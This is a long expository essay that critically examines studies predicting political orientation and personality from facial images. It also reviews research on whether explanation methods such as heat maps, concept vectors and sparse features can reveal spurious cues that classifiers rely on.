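Candidates and Facebook users choose their own portraits. To remove that choice, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people at a private US university for *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*. The participants put on a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and wiped their faces until no make-up came off. They tied back their hair, relaxed their faces and looked straight at the camera. The researchers used each participant's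 answers to five questions about voting and political attitudes to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal.

The researchers again used VGGFace2, this time with 256 numbers per face, and predicted each person's score with a model trained on all the others. After they removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the predictions correlated with the participants' political scores at *r* = 0.22. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the share of random pairs that such a model ranks correctly is

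½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

which comes to 57%.

The researchers convert the 2021 result to a correlation of 0.38. Not all of the difference can be attributed to grooming and self-presentation, because the laboratory model had far fewer faces to learn from, and the 2021 study compared only people who had chosen a political side, which makes a correlation larger.

A correlation of 0.22 is small, but it is harder to dismiss than the earlier results, because collars, beards, make-up and photo filters can't have produced it. The model's predictions also correlated with party in the official portraits of 3,401 politicians, at 0.13 overall, 0.15 in the US and Canada, and 0.08 in the UK. The correlation was 0.12 among women and 0.10 among men, so gender can't explain it. Laboratory quirks, such as a change in lighting between sessions, would not have helped the model with these portraits, but a habit of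 posture might have, if people show it in both settings.

The paper also reports that human raters did about as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, but this claim is much weaker. With a single rating per face, the correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. It rose as the researchers averaged more ratings, reached 0.21 with 11 per face, and then fell to 0.16 with 12 and 0.02 with 13. Few faces had that many ratings, so the 0.21 figure comes from only 145 people.

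Averaging cancels out some of the raters' individual errors, but if those errors are independent, averaging *k* ratings multiplies the correlation by at most √*k*. Eleven ratings could therefore raise 0.02 to about 0.07. The true correlation for one rating may have been higher, since its confidence interval extends to 0.10, but 0.21 is also the highest of 15 results. It is poor evidence that people can see what the algorithm detects.

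To explain the predictions, Kosinski and colleagues made a heat map using only the 436 participants whom three assistants had all classed as white. As in the sexual orientation study, they masked one small square at a time. The most influential areas were the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip and the corners of the mouth. Even there, masking a square changed the predicted score by no more than 0.09 standard deviations on average. Hair and background had almost no effect. This result is more convincing than it was for dating photographs, because the researchers had already made hair and backgrounds nearly uniform in the laboratory.

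The researchers then compared the average facial outlines of the most liberal and most conservative quarters of the group. The liberals had smaller lower faces. The ratio of lower-face height to the distance between the pupils correlated with liberalism at −0.14, after the researchers removed the effects of age and gender. Skin colour, eye colour, facial expression and body mass index did not predict politics reliably.

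The size of the lower face can explain only part of the classifier's success. On its own, it predicted politics with a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.22 for the classifier, so it accounts for about a quarter as much of the variation (0.11² against 0.22²). Adding it to the classifier's predictions did not improve them. The classifier may already have been using it, or the feature may have been too weak to make a difference. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that most of the relevant patterns are too subtle or intricate to name easily.

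### A larger jaw or a tilted head?

Kosinski and colleagues conclude that stable features of the face are associated with political orientation, but Andrews and colleagues think the liberals were tilting their heads forward. Tilting the head forward moves the nose and mouth down in the picture and makes the chin look smaller, which matches Kosinski and colleagues' description of the average liberal face.

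Each team interprets the heat map in its own favour. Andrews and colleagues say that it highlights the eyebrows, nostrils, lips and jawline, and that a tilt changes a face's proportions most in these places. Kosinski and colleagues mention neither the nostrils nor the jaw in their description of the same map. Even if the teams agreed on the locations, the map could not show which team is right, because a different jaw and a different angle would alter the same parts of the picture.

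The laboratory's precautions dealt better with heads turned left or right than with heads tilted up or down. The researchers checked that both ears looked the same size, and they averaged the numbers for each photograph with those for its mirror image. Both steps help against turning, but neither helps against tilting, since a face that looks down also looks down in a mirror. To prevent tilting, the researchers relied on telling participants to hold their chins at a right angle to the body and on checking by eye that the chin faced the camera.

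Kosinski and colleagues concede that head orientation may have played some role, but they doubt it was substantial, because its correlation with politics was only 0.10 even in the uncontrolled photographs used in 2021. The 58% that Kosinski reported for Facebook users converts to about 0.14. Their argument is reasonable for the classifier as a whole, which had a correlation of 0.22, but not for the finding about lower faces, which rests on correlations about as weak as head orientation's (0.11 and −0.14).

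Some rough geometry shows how much tilt the finding would need. Suppose the underside of the chin is a height *L* below the base of the nose and a distance *D* behind it. When the head tilts forward by an angle θ, the height of the lower face in the picture becomes

*L* cos θ − *D* sin θ,

while the distance between the pupils stays the same. The reported correlation implies that the lower faces of the most liberal quarter were about 3% smaller than those of the most conservative quarter. With *L* = 6.3 cm and *D* = 1.5 cm, which are plausible for an adult, the liberals would have had to tilt their heads six degrees further forward on average.

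That is a lot for people posing under supervision, so tilt may not be the full explanation. But the correlation is uncertain, and at the weak end of its confidence interval, a difference of two or three degrees would be enough.

Researchers could use three-dimensional scans to decide between the two readings. The distance from nose to chin in a scan is the same at any angle, so they could measure whether liberals really have smaller lower faces. They could also turn all the scans to the same angle, make pictures from them and run the classifier again. If the correlation stayed near 0.22, tilt could not explain it. Kosinski and colleagues say that scans would allow more control.

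The existing photographs might already help distinguish a forward head tilt from a small chin. They show the ears, which are well behind the rest of the face, so a forward tilt raises them relative to the eyes, while a small chin does not.

Andrews and colleagues propose having participants hold a bite bar between their teeth to keep their heads still. This would reduce tilting, but it would also part the teeth and so change the lower face, which is the part in dispute. They add that even keeping the head perfectly still would not establish that biology links faces to politics.

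### Personality from selfies and LinkedIn

Research on personality has produced fewer explanations. Most of it uses a standard set of traits called the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020), 12,447 Russian-speaking volunteers filled in a questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves. One network turned each face into 128 numbers, and a second used those numbers to predict the questionnaire scores.

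The correlations between predicted and actual scores for people outside the training data ranged from 0.14 for women's openness to 0.36 for men's conscientiousness. The average was 0.24, which means the networks ranked about 58% of random pairs of people correctly.

The paper's only visual illustration is a set of composite faces. For each trait, Kachur and colleagues averaged the photographs of the 100 people with the highest questionnaire scores and, separately, those of the 100 with the lowest. Because they did not select people by the networks' predictions, the composites show how the two groups' photographs differed, but not necessarily what the networks used.

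Kachur and colleagues asked for photographs with neutral expressions and no make-up, but they accepted heads tilted up or down by as much as 15 degrees, far more than the tilt at issue in the political study. They admit that they cannot separate the effects of make-up, camera angle and slight expressions from those of the face itself. They still describe the study as new evidence that personality is related to "individual facial appearance".

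The correlations between predicted traits give a better clue to what the networks learned. In the questionnaires, people who were more open also tended to be slightly more agreeable, with correlations of 0.20 for men and 0.23 for women. In the predictions, these correlations were negative, at about −0.3 for men and −0.2 for women. Among women, the correlation between conscientiousness and neuroticism was −0.51 in the questionnaires and −0.77 in the predictions.

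This pattern would arise if the networks used the same few cues for several traits, so that one property of a photograph raised one predicted score and lowered another. Kachur and colleagues suggest that the stronger correlations may have a biological basis, but they also say that differences in picture quality could explain them. In either case, a score for openness that falls as agreeableness rises does not behave like openness.

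Economists have since used an updated version of these networks, trained on 128,453 people. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) ran it on the LinkedIn portraits of 96,909 MBA graduates of US business schools. They call the resulting scores the "Photo Big 5" and compare them with the graduates' careers.

The scores did predict pay. Guenzel and colleagues ranked the graduates by the combination of scores that best predicted pay, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. In their first jobs after business school, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more and women 11.8% more. Controlling for race, age, attractiveness, business school and several properties of the photograph reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. A data company estimated the pay figures from details such as job title, employer and location.

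It is less clear whether these gaps have anything to do with personality. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary?*, the graduates never took a personality test, so nobody could check the scores against their answers. In the original Russian sample, the highest correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores was 0.36, which means they shared only 13% of their variation. The other 87% reflects something else about the photographs or the people in them, which could predict pay by itself. A well-lit portrait, for example, might indicate wealth or an employer that hires photographers.

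Guenzel and colleagues did control for some such cues, including blur, glasses, smiling and signs of retouching, but their list does not include head angle or make-up. For the 273 people who also had a business school directory photograph, taken about eight years earlier, they found that the scores from the two photographs agreed closely. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect one-off lighting or pose. It doesn't show that they measure personality, because nose shape and many grooming habits are also stable over time.

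Guenzel and colleagues' best evidence is indirect. Earlier questionnaire studies had found that conscientious people do better in education and at work, while extraverted people do better only at work. The photo scores show the same pattern for business school rankings and men's starting pay. Other results fit less well. For example, agreeableness was linked to higher-ranked schools for men but lower-ranked schools for women. The comparison also doesn't show whether the effects were similar in size, because the researchers rescaled each set of results so that its strongest trait equalled 1.

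To show how a network "might 'see'" differences in conscientiousness, Guenzel and colleagues reproduce one of the Russian composites, although the people in it were chosen by questionnaire. They list genes, hormones and other people's reactions as possible links between face and personality, and leave the precise mechanisms to other researchers. In a later version of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) add that people earn more when their photo scores suit their occupation. This further prediction about careers does not identify what in a portrait produces the score. The researchers say they are not recommending the technique for hiring.

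### The width of the face

An explanation that did name a feature, such as a wide face, would be informative only if researchers could measure the feature reliably and knew what it indicated. One measure of how wide a face is relative to its height, the facial width-to-height ratio, is the distance between the cheekbones divided by the distance from the brow to the upper lip. It has been popular in research on faces and behaviour, and both Kachur and colleagues and Guenzel and colleagues mention studies of it among their reasons for expecting faces to reveal personality.

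Those studies had linked wide faces in men to aggression, cheating and exploiting other people's trust. Kosinski (2017) looked at the main results of ten of them and found that the average sample size was 40 and half the samples had fewer than 25 people. In one study, the ratio correlated at 0.54 with the penalty minutes of 21 hockey players. Most of the results were barely statistically significant, which suggests that researchers may have left less striking results unpublished.

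Kosinski then measured the ratio in Facebook photographs of 137,163 people who had taken personality and other psychological tests. None of the 55 scales correlated substantially with it. For the Big Five, the strongest correlation was 0.075, and all five traits together accounted for 1% of the variation in women's ratios and 0.5% in men's. People with wider faces described themselves as slightly more agreeable, the opposite of what the earlier studies would suggest. These were self-reports, so they don't directly refute experiments on behaviour, but they make it hard to treat a wide face as a general sign of an aggressive character.

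The ratio was also hard to measure. For people with two photographs, the two measurements correlated at only 0.60, even though Kosinski had used only pictures in which the head was within two degrees of facing the camera. The correlation was 0.76 in the sharpest pictures. The measured ratio therefore depends partly on the photograph, not just on the shape of the person's skull.

In the Danish study, Rasmussen and colleagues used the ratio to measure masculinity. They found almost no correlation with the classifier's predictions and concluded that masculinity was unconnected to them. But the ratio is a poor measure of masculinity. Based on the averages in Kosinski's large sample, a randomly chosen man would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen woman only about 60% of the time, though the figure was around 70% in a smaller set of better pictures. The Danish classifier could have responded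 to a heavy brow or a square jaw without its predictions correlating with the ratio.

Rasmussen and colleagues' measure of attractiveness has a similar weakness. It came from a network they had trained on other people's ratings of faces, and its typical error for women was about 0.64 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Its scores for the female candidates had a standard deviation of only 0.28. With errors that large, the weak correlation between attractiveness and the predictions could mean either that the classifier hardly relied on attractiveness or that the network measured it poorly.

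## Can explanation methods find a spurious cue nobody suspected?

The heat map in the Danish study showed that the classifier used the shirt collar, but nobody knows what other cues it used, so nobody can tell how many the map missed. Every study of personal traits has this problem. Even a heat map that matches the researchers' expectations may have missed an important cue.

Researchers need classifiers whose cue they already know to measure how often explanation methods succeed. They can plant a cue, as in the lipstick experiment, and check that the classifier relies on it. The harder test is whether an explanation reveals the cue to someone who has not been told about it.

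In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an earlier, less demanding test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heat maps should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed and mostly traced the edges in the picture. A method that fails this check is a poor guide to what a network has learned, but passing doesn't show that a method can find a spurious cue.

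### Tags, stripes and blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of arthritic knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one category. For example, the classifier had to sort the hands into five stages of development, and the tag appeared only on hands in the "pre-puberty" stage.

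To confirm that a classifier relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that lacked it and that the classifier had put in another category. They then counted how many images switched to the planted category. If more than 85% switched, they called the classifier spurious. If fewer than 10% switched for every cue and category, they called it normal, or clean.

They then tested three families of explanation methods: heat maps, concept activation vectors and rankings of influential training images. The heat maps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over slightly noisy copies of an image. They scored the maps with an index of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays. The "ideal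 map" highlights only the cue.

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious classifier and ideal map, cue in the image | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and clean classifiers, no cue in the image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and clean classifiers, cue in the image | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Clean classifier and ideal map, cue in the image | 0.46–0.61 | not given |

The first row shows that the maps found the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but failed to find blur even in blurred images. (The exact figures for blur are uncertain because another table in the paper gives much higher scores under a label that the paper does not define, but the paper does state that every method struggled with blur.) This failure matters for photographs of people because a photo filter or a different camera changes a picture in much the same way as blur does.

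The last row shows the false alarms, where the clean classifiers' maps highlighted the tag although those classifiers did not rely on it. For the dog photographs, the clean classifiers' plain-gradient maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious classifiers' were (0.71), so someone looking for the tag would have had slightly more reason to suspect a clean classifier than a spurious one.

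Part of the explanation may be that letters have sharp edges. Guided backpropagation had failed the 2018 check by tracing edges. In all three collections, it was the best method at finding the tag in spurious classifiers, but it also raised the most false alarms in clean ones. The clean classifiers may also have responded to the tag a little, since a classifier passes the test for being clean as long as the tag doesn't change the predicted category.

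The second row represents someone who doesn't know about the cue and looks only at ordinary images. If the spurious and clean classifiers' maps look alike, the maps won't alert that person. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning. That conclusion is reasonable for guided backpropagation, which scored 0.75 with the tag. The other three methods scored below 0.4, which by the paper's rule of thumb means that the maps looked rather different. But two clean classifiers trained from different random weights may also produce different maps. Without that comparison, a low score doesn't show that the maps reveal the cue.

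Concept activation vectors did better in that they raised no false alarms about clean classifiers. When the researchers tested for each spurious cue explicitly, the vectors detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. Scores for legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not reveal any problem.

Ranking the training images was the only method that responded to all three cues. For a test image with the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had the cue when the classifier was spurious. But a common quality measure for these rankings, which counts how many of the top images belong to the same category as the test image, could mislead a developer because it improved when the classifier was spurious.

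Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that cuts images into segments and groups similar ones, so nobody has to name a concept in advance. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### What users made of the explanations

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

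| Explanation shown | Clean, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Clean, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the spurious classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning.

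Heat maps and concept scores did help slightly. Without a warning, they lowered the median rating of the spurious classifier from 4 to 3 and left the clean classifier's at 4, so they made people warier of the spurious one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer may well release the classifier. The training images lowered both ratings equally, which suggests that they made people more doubtful in general without helping them detect the spurious cue.

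The participants also had an advantage that researchers on personal traits lack, because most people know what a dog looks like and can tell that a tag or a stripe isn't part of one. A heat map of a conservative's mouth gives the viewer much less reason to suspect a spurious cue, since nobody knows what a conservative's mouth should look like.

### A trained detector in place of the viewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that similarity scores are hard to interpret and that researchers cannot use them to compare different kinds of explanation. In one of their checks, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for finding a planted stripe, while perfect maps scored 1.

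Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier, the detector. The planted cues were a small square, a stripe and faint noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 clean classifiers to recognise simple shapes. The detector received one explanation at a time and predicted which kind of classifier it came from. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The score is the detector's accuracy, so guessing would give about 50%.

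| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Every method did better than chance for every cue, including the noise. With the 3D scenes, the detector was over 98% accurate even when the image had no cue and came from a category that had never had one. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see nothing unusual in those heat maps. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about spurious cues in a form that people can't perceive.

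This does not contradict the user study. Adebayo and colleagues looked for visible differences and asked people to judge, whereas Cardozo and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn to recognise any difference.

The researchers trained the detector on 140 classifiers, knowing which ones relied on the spurious cue, and then tested it on the same cue. The paper calls the cue "unknown" only because the detector wasn't given a description of it. A developer who suspects nothing has no known spurious classifiers to train a detector on. A better test would be to train the detector on classifiers that rely on stripes and see whether it detects those that rely on noise. The toy images are another limitation, since classifiers of coloured blocks may leave clearer traces in their explanations than classifiers of faces.

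### When a correct explanation raises a false alarm

Some false alarms have nothing to do with a poor method. Let *z* be a trait, coded +1 or −1, and let *n* be the lighting in a photograph, which is unrelated to the trait. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that people with the trait have brighter faces. A classifier receives two inputs:

input 1 = *z* + *n* (brightness of the face)

input 2 = *n* (brightness of the wall behind it)

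The face alone is an unreliable guide, because a bright face may just mean a bright room. The wall alone is useless. But together they are perfect:

input 1 − input 2 = (*z* + *n*) − *n* = *z*

The best classifier therefore gives the face a weight of +1 and the wall a weight of −1. A gradient map ignores the sign, so it shows them as equally important.

Other methods can even rank the wall above the face. For someone without the trait (*z* = −1) in a bright room (*n* = 3), the face has a brightness of 2 and the wall 3, so the score is −1. Setting the face to zero changes the score by 2, and setting the wall to zero changes it by 3. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give attributions of the same sizes. A counterfactual image would also change the wall, because the smallest edit that raises the score to zero brightens the face by ½ and darkens the wall by ½.

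Statisticians call an input like the wall a suppressor. It is unrelated to the thing being predicted but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. The explanations correctly show that the classifier uses the wall, but a researcher who concludes that people with the trait stand in front of different walls will be wrong.

Retraining without the wall would not correct the mistake. If the lighting follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the best classifier that sees only the face is right Φ(½) ≈ 69% of the time, down from 100%, and this drop would seem to confirm that the wall gave the trait away. Removing the wall would also make the classifier's score depend on the lighting, which is the kind of flaw the researcher hoped to avoid.

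Heat inside the face can also be ambiguous. The nostrils in a portrait give some indication of the camera's height, so a classifier might use them to correct the apparent size of the jaw. Heat on the nostrils could then mean either that the classifier is using the camera angle as a cue or that it is correcting for that angle.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use examples like this to argue that the field lacks a definition of a correct explanation. They propose that, at minimum, a method should give importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction), counterfactuals and the usual versions of Shapley values all fail this requirement. The common practice of checking an explanation by removing the features it highlights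 also fails, for the reason shown in the retraining example.

For linear models, a method called Pattern meets the requirement in these examples. It relates each input separately to the model's output. In the example, the output is *z*, which correlates with the face but not the wall, so Pattern gives the wall a score of zero. Newer versions extend Pattern to some non-linear models.

The requirement is too strict in one respect, because some features are informative only in combination with others. Suppose that glasses make a trait more likely among men and less likely, by the same amount, among women. In a balanced group, glasses would have no overall association with the trait, but a classifier that also had information about gender could use them to predict it. An explanation that highlighted the glasses would then be useful despite failing the requirement.

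It is also unclear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that various methods could not reject suppressors in simulations, but describes the effect of suppressors in real applications as hard to estimate. It recommends simulations with realistic data from each field.

Haufe and colleagues want developers to stop inventing algorithms first and looking for uses afterwards. Developers would instead establish what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. This seems right for personal traits, where researchers have used the same heat map to try to settle both whether the classifier responds to the background and whether the background reveals the trait, which are separate problems.

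### What the impossibility theorems rule out

There are also mathematical limits on what some explanations can reveal about the model itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the importances it assigns add up to the difference between the model's score for an image and its average score over a baseline. A method is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the importance it would have had on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

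The main theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take any value in some interval around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside that interval. A black baseline image usually satisfies this. Second, the set of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

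Now suppose someone uses a feature's importance to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "the score does not change when this feature changes slightly" and "the score does change". Under these assumptions, every such test satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first description, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly accepting the second. Each is calculated for the least favourable model that fits the description. Someone could reach the same limit by ignoring the explanation and tossing a coin.

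A model whose only feature is brightness shows why. Brightness is 0 in the baseline and 0.8 in the photograph, so completeness forces its importance to equal *f*(0.8) − *f*(0). In one model, the score climbs from 0 to 1 by the time brightness reaches 0.5, then stays flat. In another, it stays at 0 until brightness reaches 0.7, then climbs steeply, passing through 1 at 0.8. Brightness has an importance of 1 in both, but slightly brightening the photograph changes only the second model's score. A third model's score could start at 0, rise, and then fall steeply back through 0 at 0.8. Brightness would then get zero importance although the model is very sensitive to it. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a model may ignore all of them but one.

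The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns the worst case among all models that its assumptions allow, and training may rarely produce the worst ones. It also covers only changes near the feature's actual value. In the one-feature example, the importance correctly measures the effect of lowering brightness all the way to the baseline. With several features, it can fail to measure even that, as the two-patch rules showed.

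Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on networks trained on five tables of numerical data and three sets of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in nearly every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tables, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The image results are weaker evidence about cues such as collars or make-up than they appear, because each "feature" in those tests was a single pixel.

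The researchers' alternative is to change the feature many times and record the score. Suppose the score never changes faster than the feature does, and the aim is to detect a change of at least 1% in the score when the feature changes by up to 5%. Their formula gives

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

for *n* trials on one pixel, so five trials are enough for 92%, with no false alarms. For ten pixels at once, such as a small watermark, they put the cost at roughly 20,000 trials for over 90%. At that rate of growth, 20 pixels would take about 200 million. The method is reliable once someone has named a small feature to test, but it can't search a whole photograph for a cue that nobody suspects.

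### Cues that explanations did uncover

Explanations have nevertheless found cues that nobody was looking for. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended signals from people. The researchers examined two classifiers that were trained on a popular collection of 9,963 photographs and recognised horses well. The heat maps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner of the photograph for the other, an older type of classifier.

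About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in that corner, and researchers had overlooked it. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but barely affected the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

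The same researchers used their method, SpRAy, to search thousands of heat maps. It sorts the maps for a category into groups that look alike, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of every map. For the older classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide pictures. It also exposed a cue that the deep network was using for aeroplanes. The researchers had filled in the borders of pictures to make them square, and the filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. They had missed this cue when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output.

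Grouping heat maps works well when a cue sits in a recognisable place and appears in only some of the images, because the heat maps that show it then stand out. It would probably not have exposed the difference in source in the criminality study, because every photograph of a criminal came from the authorities and there would have been no second group to compare.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found similar cues in networks that other developers build on (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024). One of these networks treated X-rays of COVID patients as similar because they had text printed on them. A classifier built on it was 88.6% accurate overall, with the two diagnoses weighted equally, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID in the collection that supplied all the COVID cases. Researchers who build trait classifiers on an existing face-recognition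 network also risk inheriting any spurious cues it relies on.

Kauffmann and colleagues also found a cue spread over the whole image, in a program that detects manufacturing defects. They divided the program's score among levels of detail, from coarse to fine, as well as among pixels, and found that part of it came from very fine detail unrelated to the defects. When they switched to a smoother way of resizing the pictures, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Dividing a score by level of detail might expose a background blur, since blurring removes fine detail, but someone has to think of doing it.

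Other researchers search inside the network and ask a person to judge what they find. For *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), a researcher spent about 45 seconds on each category in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, looking at the category's ten most promising components. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 categories remained. Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for photographs that showed only the spurious feature. Several networks labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird" when the pictures contained no hummingbird.

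Sparse features have also worked on text about people. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier mostly learned gender. They used sparse autoencoders to list the features that influenced its answers, judged which ones were irrelevant to the job, and switched those off. On balanced data, accuracy rose from about 62% to 88%, and to 93% after further training. A classifier trained on balanced data from the start did no better.

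This is impressive because the researchers made the correction without any biographies of male nurses or female professors. But they had planted the problem themselves, and a feature that responds to "she" is easy to recognise. As with the bird feeder, the person judging the features also knew what was irrelevant. Someone judging a classifier of political orientation from faces might have to decide whether to switch off a feature for narrow lips without knowing whether it reflected anatomy.

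### Race in X-rays

A signal may also have no particular location. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which doctors cannot do. The AUCs for X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the networks also worked on images from other hospitals.

The researchers looked for an explanation but did not find one. Neither body mass index (AUC 0.55) nor the patients' diseases (AUC 0.61) predicted race well enough to account for the result. Heat maps did not single out any part of the body. The networks could still predict race when the researchers covered parts of the image or filtered out either the coarse or the fine detail.

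A map of regions or of levels of detail would therefore not have identified the signal. It could be a physical difference found throughout the body, a difference in how hospitals take or process X-rays, or several weak cues that can replace one another. These possibilities have very different implications, and the explanations could not show which was correct. Someone who saw a heatmap with highlights scattered over the whole chest might be reassured because no tag or border stood out.

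### Heat maps and biased advice

Even when a heat map exposes a problem, the person looking at it still has to act on what it shows. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with breathing problems, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice was deliberately biased. For example, one model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older. The researchers showed half the clinicians heat maps along with the advice.

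Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points (calculated from unrounded figures) was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from the heat maps lowering accuracy by 2.7 points to raising it by 7.2. The heat maps may have helped a little, but they did not prevent most of the loss in accuracy.

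About two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so they resembled the participants in the dog-breed study who got no warning. Training might improve the result. But the clinicians knew how to read the images, and other doctors had agreed on the right answers. A recruiter or police officer looking at a heat map of a stranger's face would have neither advantage.

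### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made it much easier to follow up a suspicion. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start with a few images that contain a suspected cue, which they find by looking for unusual heat maps or unusual features inside the network. They compute a concept vector *v* from these images and score every other image by

*v* · *a*

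where *a* is the network's activity for that image. A person checks the images with the highest scores and corrects the labels, and the researchers compute the vector again. This finds most examples of a cue without anyone having to look through the whole collection. The researchers used it on three kinds of medical image and on heart recordings, and found and reduced reliance on both planted and naturally occurring cues.

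Pahde and colleagues distinguish cues with a clear location, such as plasters and rulers in pictures of skin, from cues without one, such as a slight change in colour or brightness from a different scanner. A concept vector can represent both kinds, but only the first kind can be marked on the image for a person to check. A search that starts without labelled examples may not find a vector for the cue. Cues can also be entangled with real evidence. For example, a network's feature for the colours of a skin cancer may also respond to skin tone.

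*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) warns that heat maps can also miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations. The head tilt at issue in the laboratory study of politics would alter a portrait in a similar way, so heat maps could miss a model's reliance on it.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared ways of correcting classifiers when data are scarce and the spurious cue is very strong. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses images edited to reverse the classifier's answer as extra training data. There is now good evidence, then, that explanations can help repair a classifier.

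Detection was the weaker step. Most of the correction methods require labels showing which training images contain the cue, and people can rarely label them all by hand. Delzer and Bender tried using SpRAy to supply the labels, but it performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the link between cue and category. With so few exceptions, the researchers also could not reliably tell which version of a corrected classifier was best. The collar example has 100 exceptions among its 1,000 portraits, but the criminality study had none.

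## What does a correct explanation of the model say about people?

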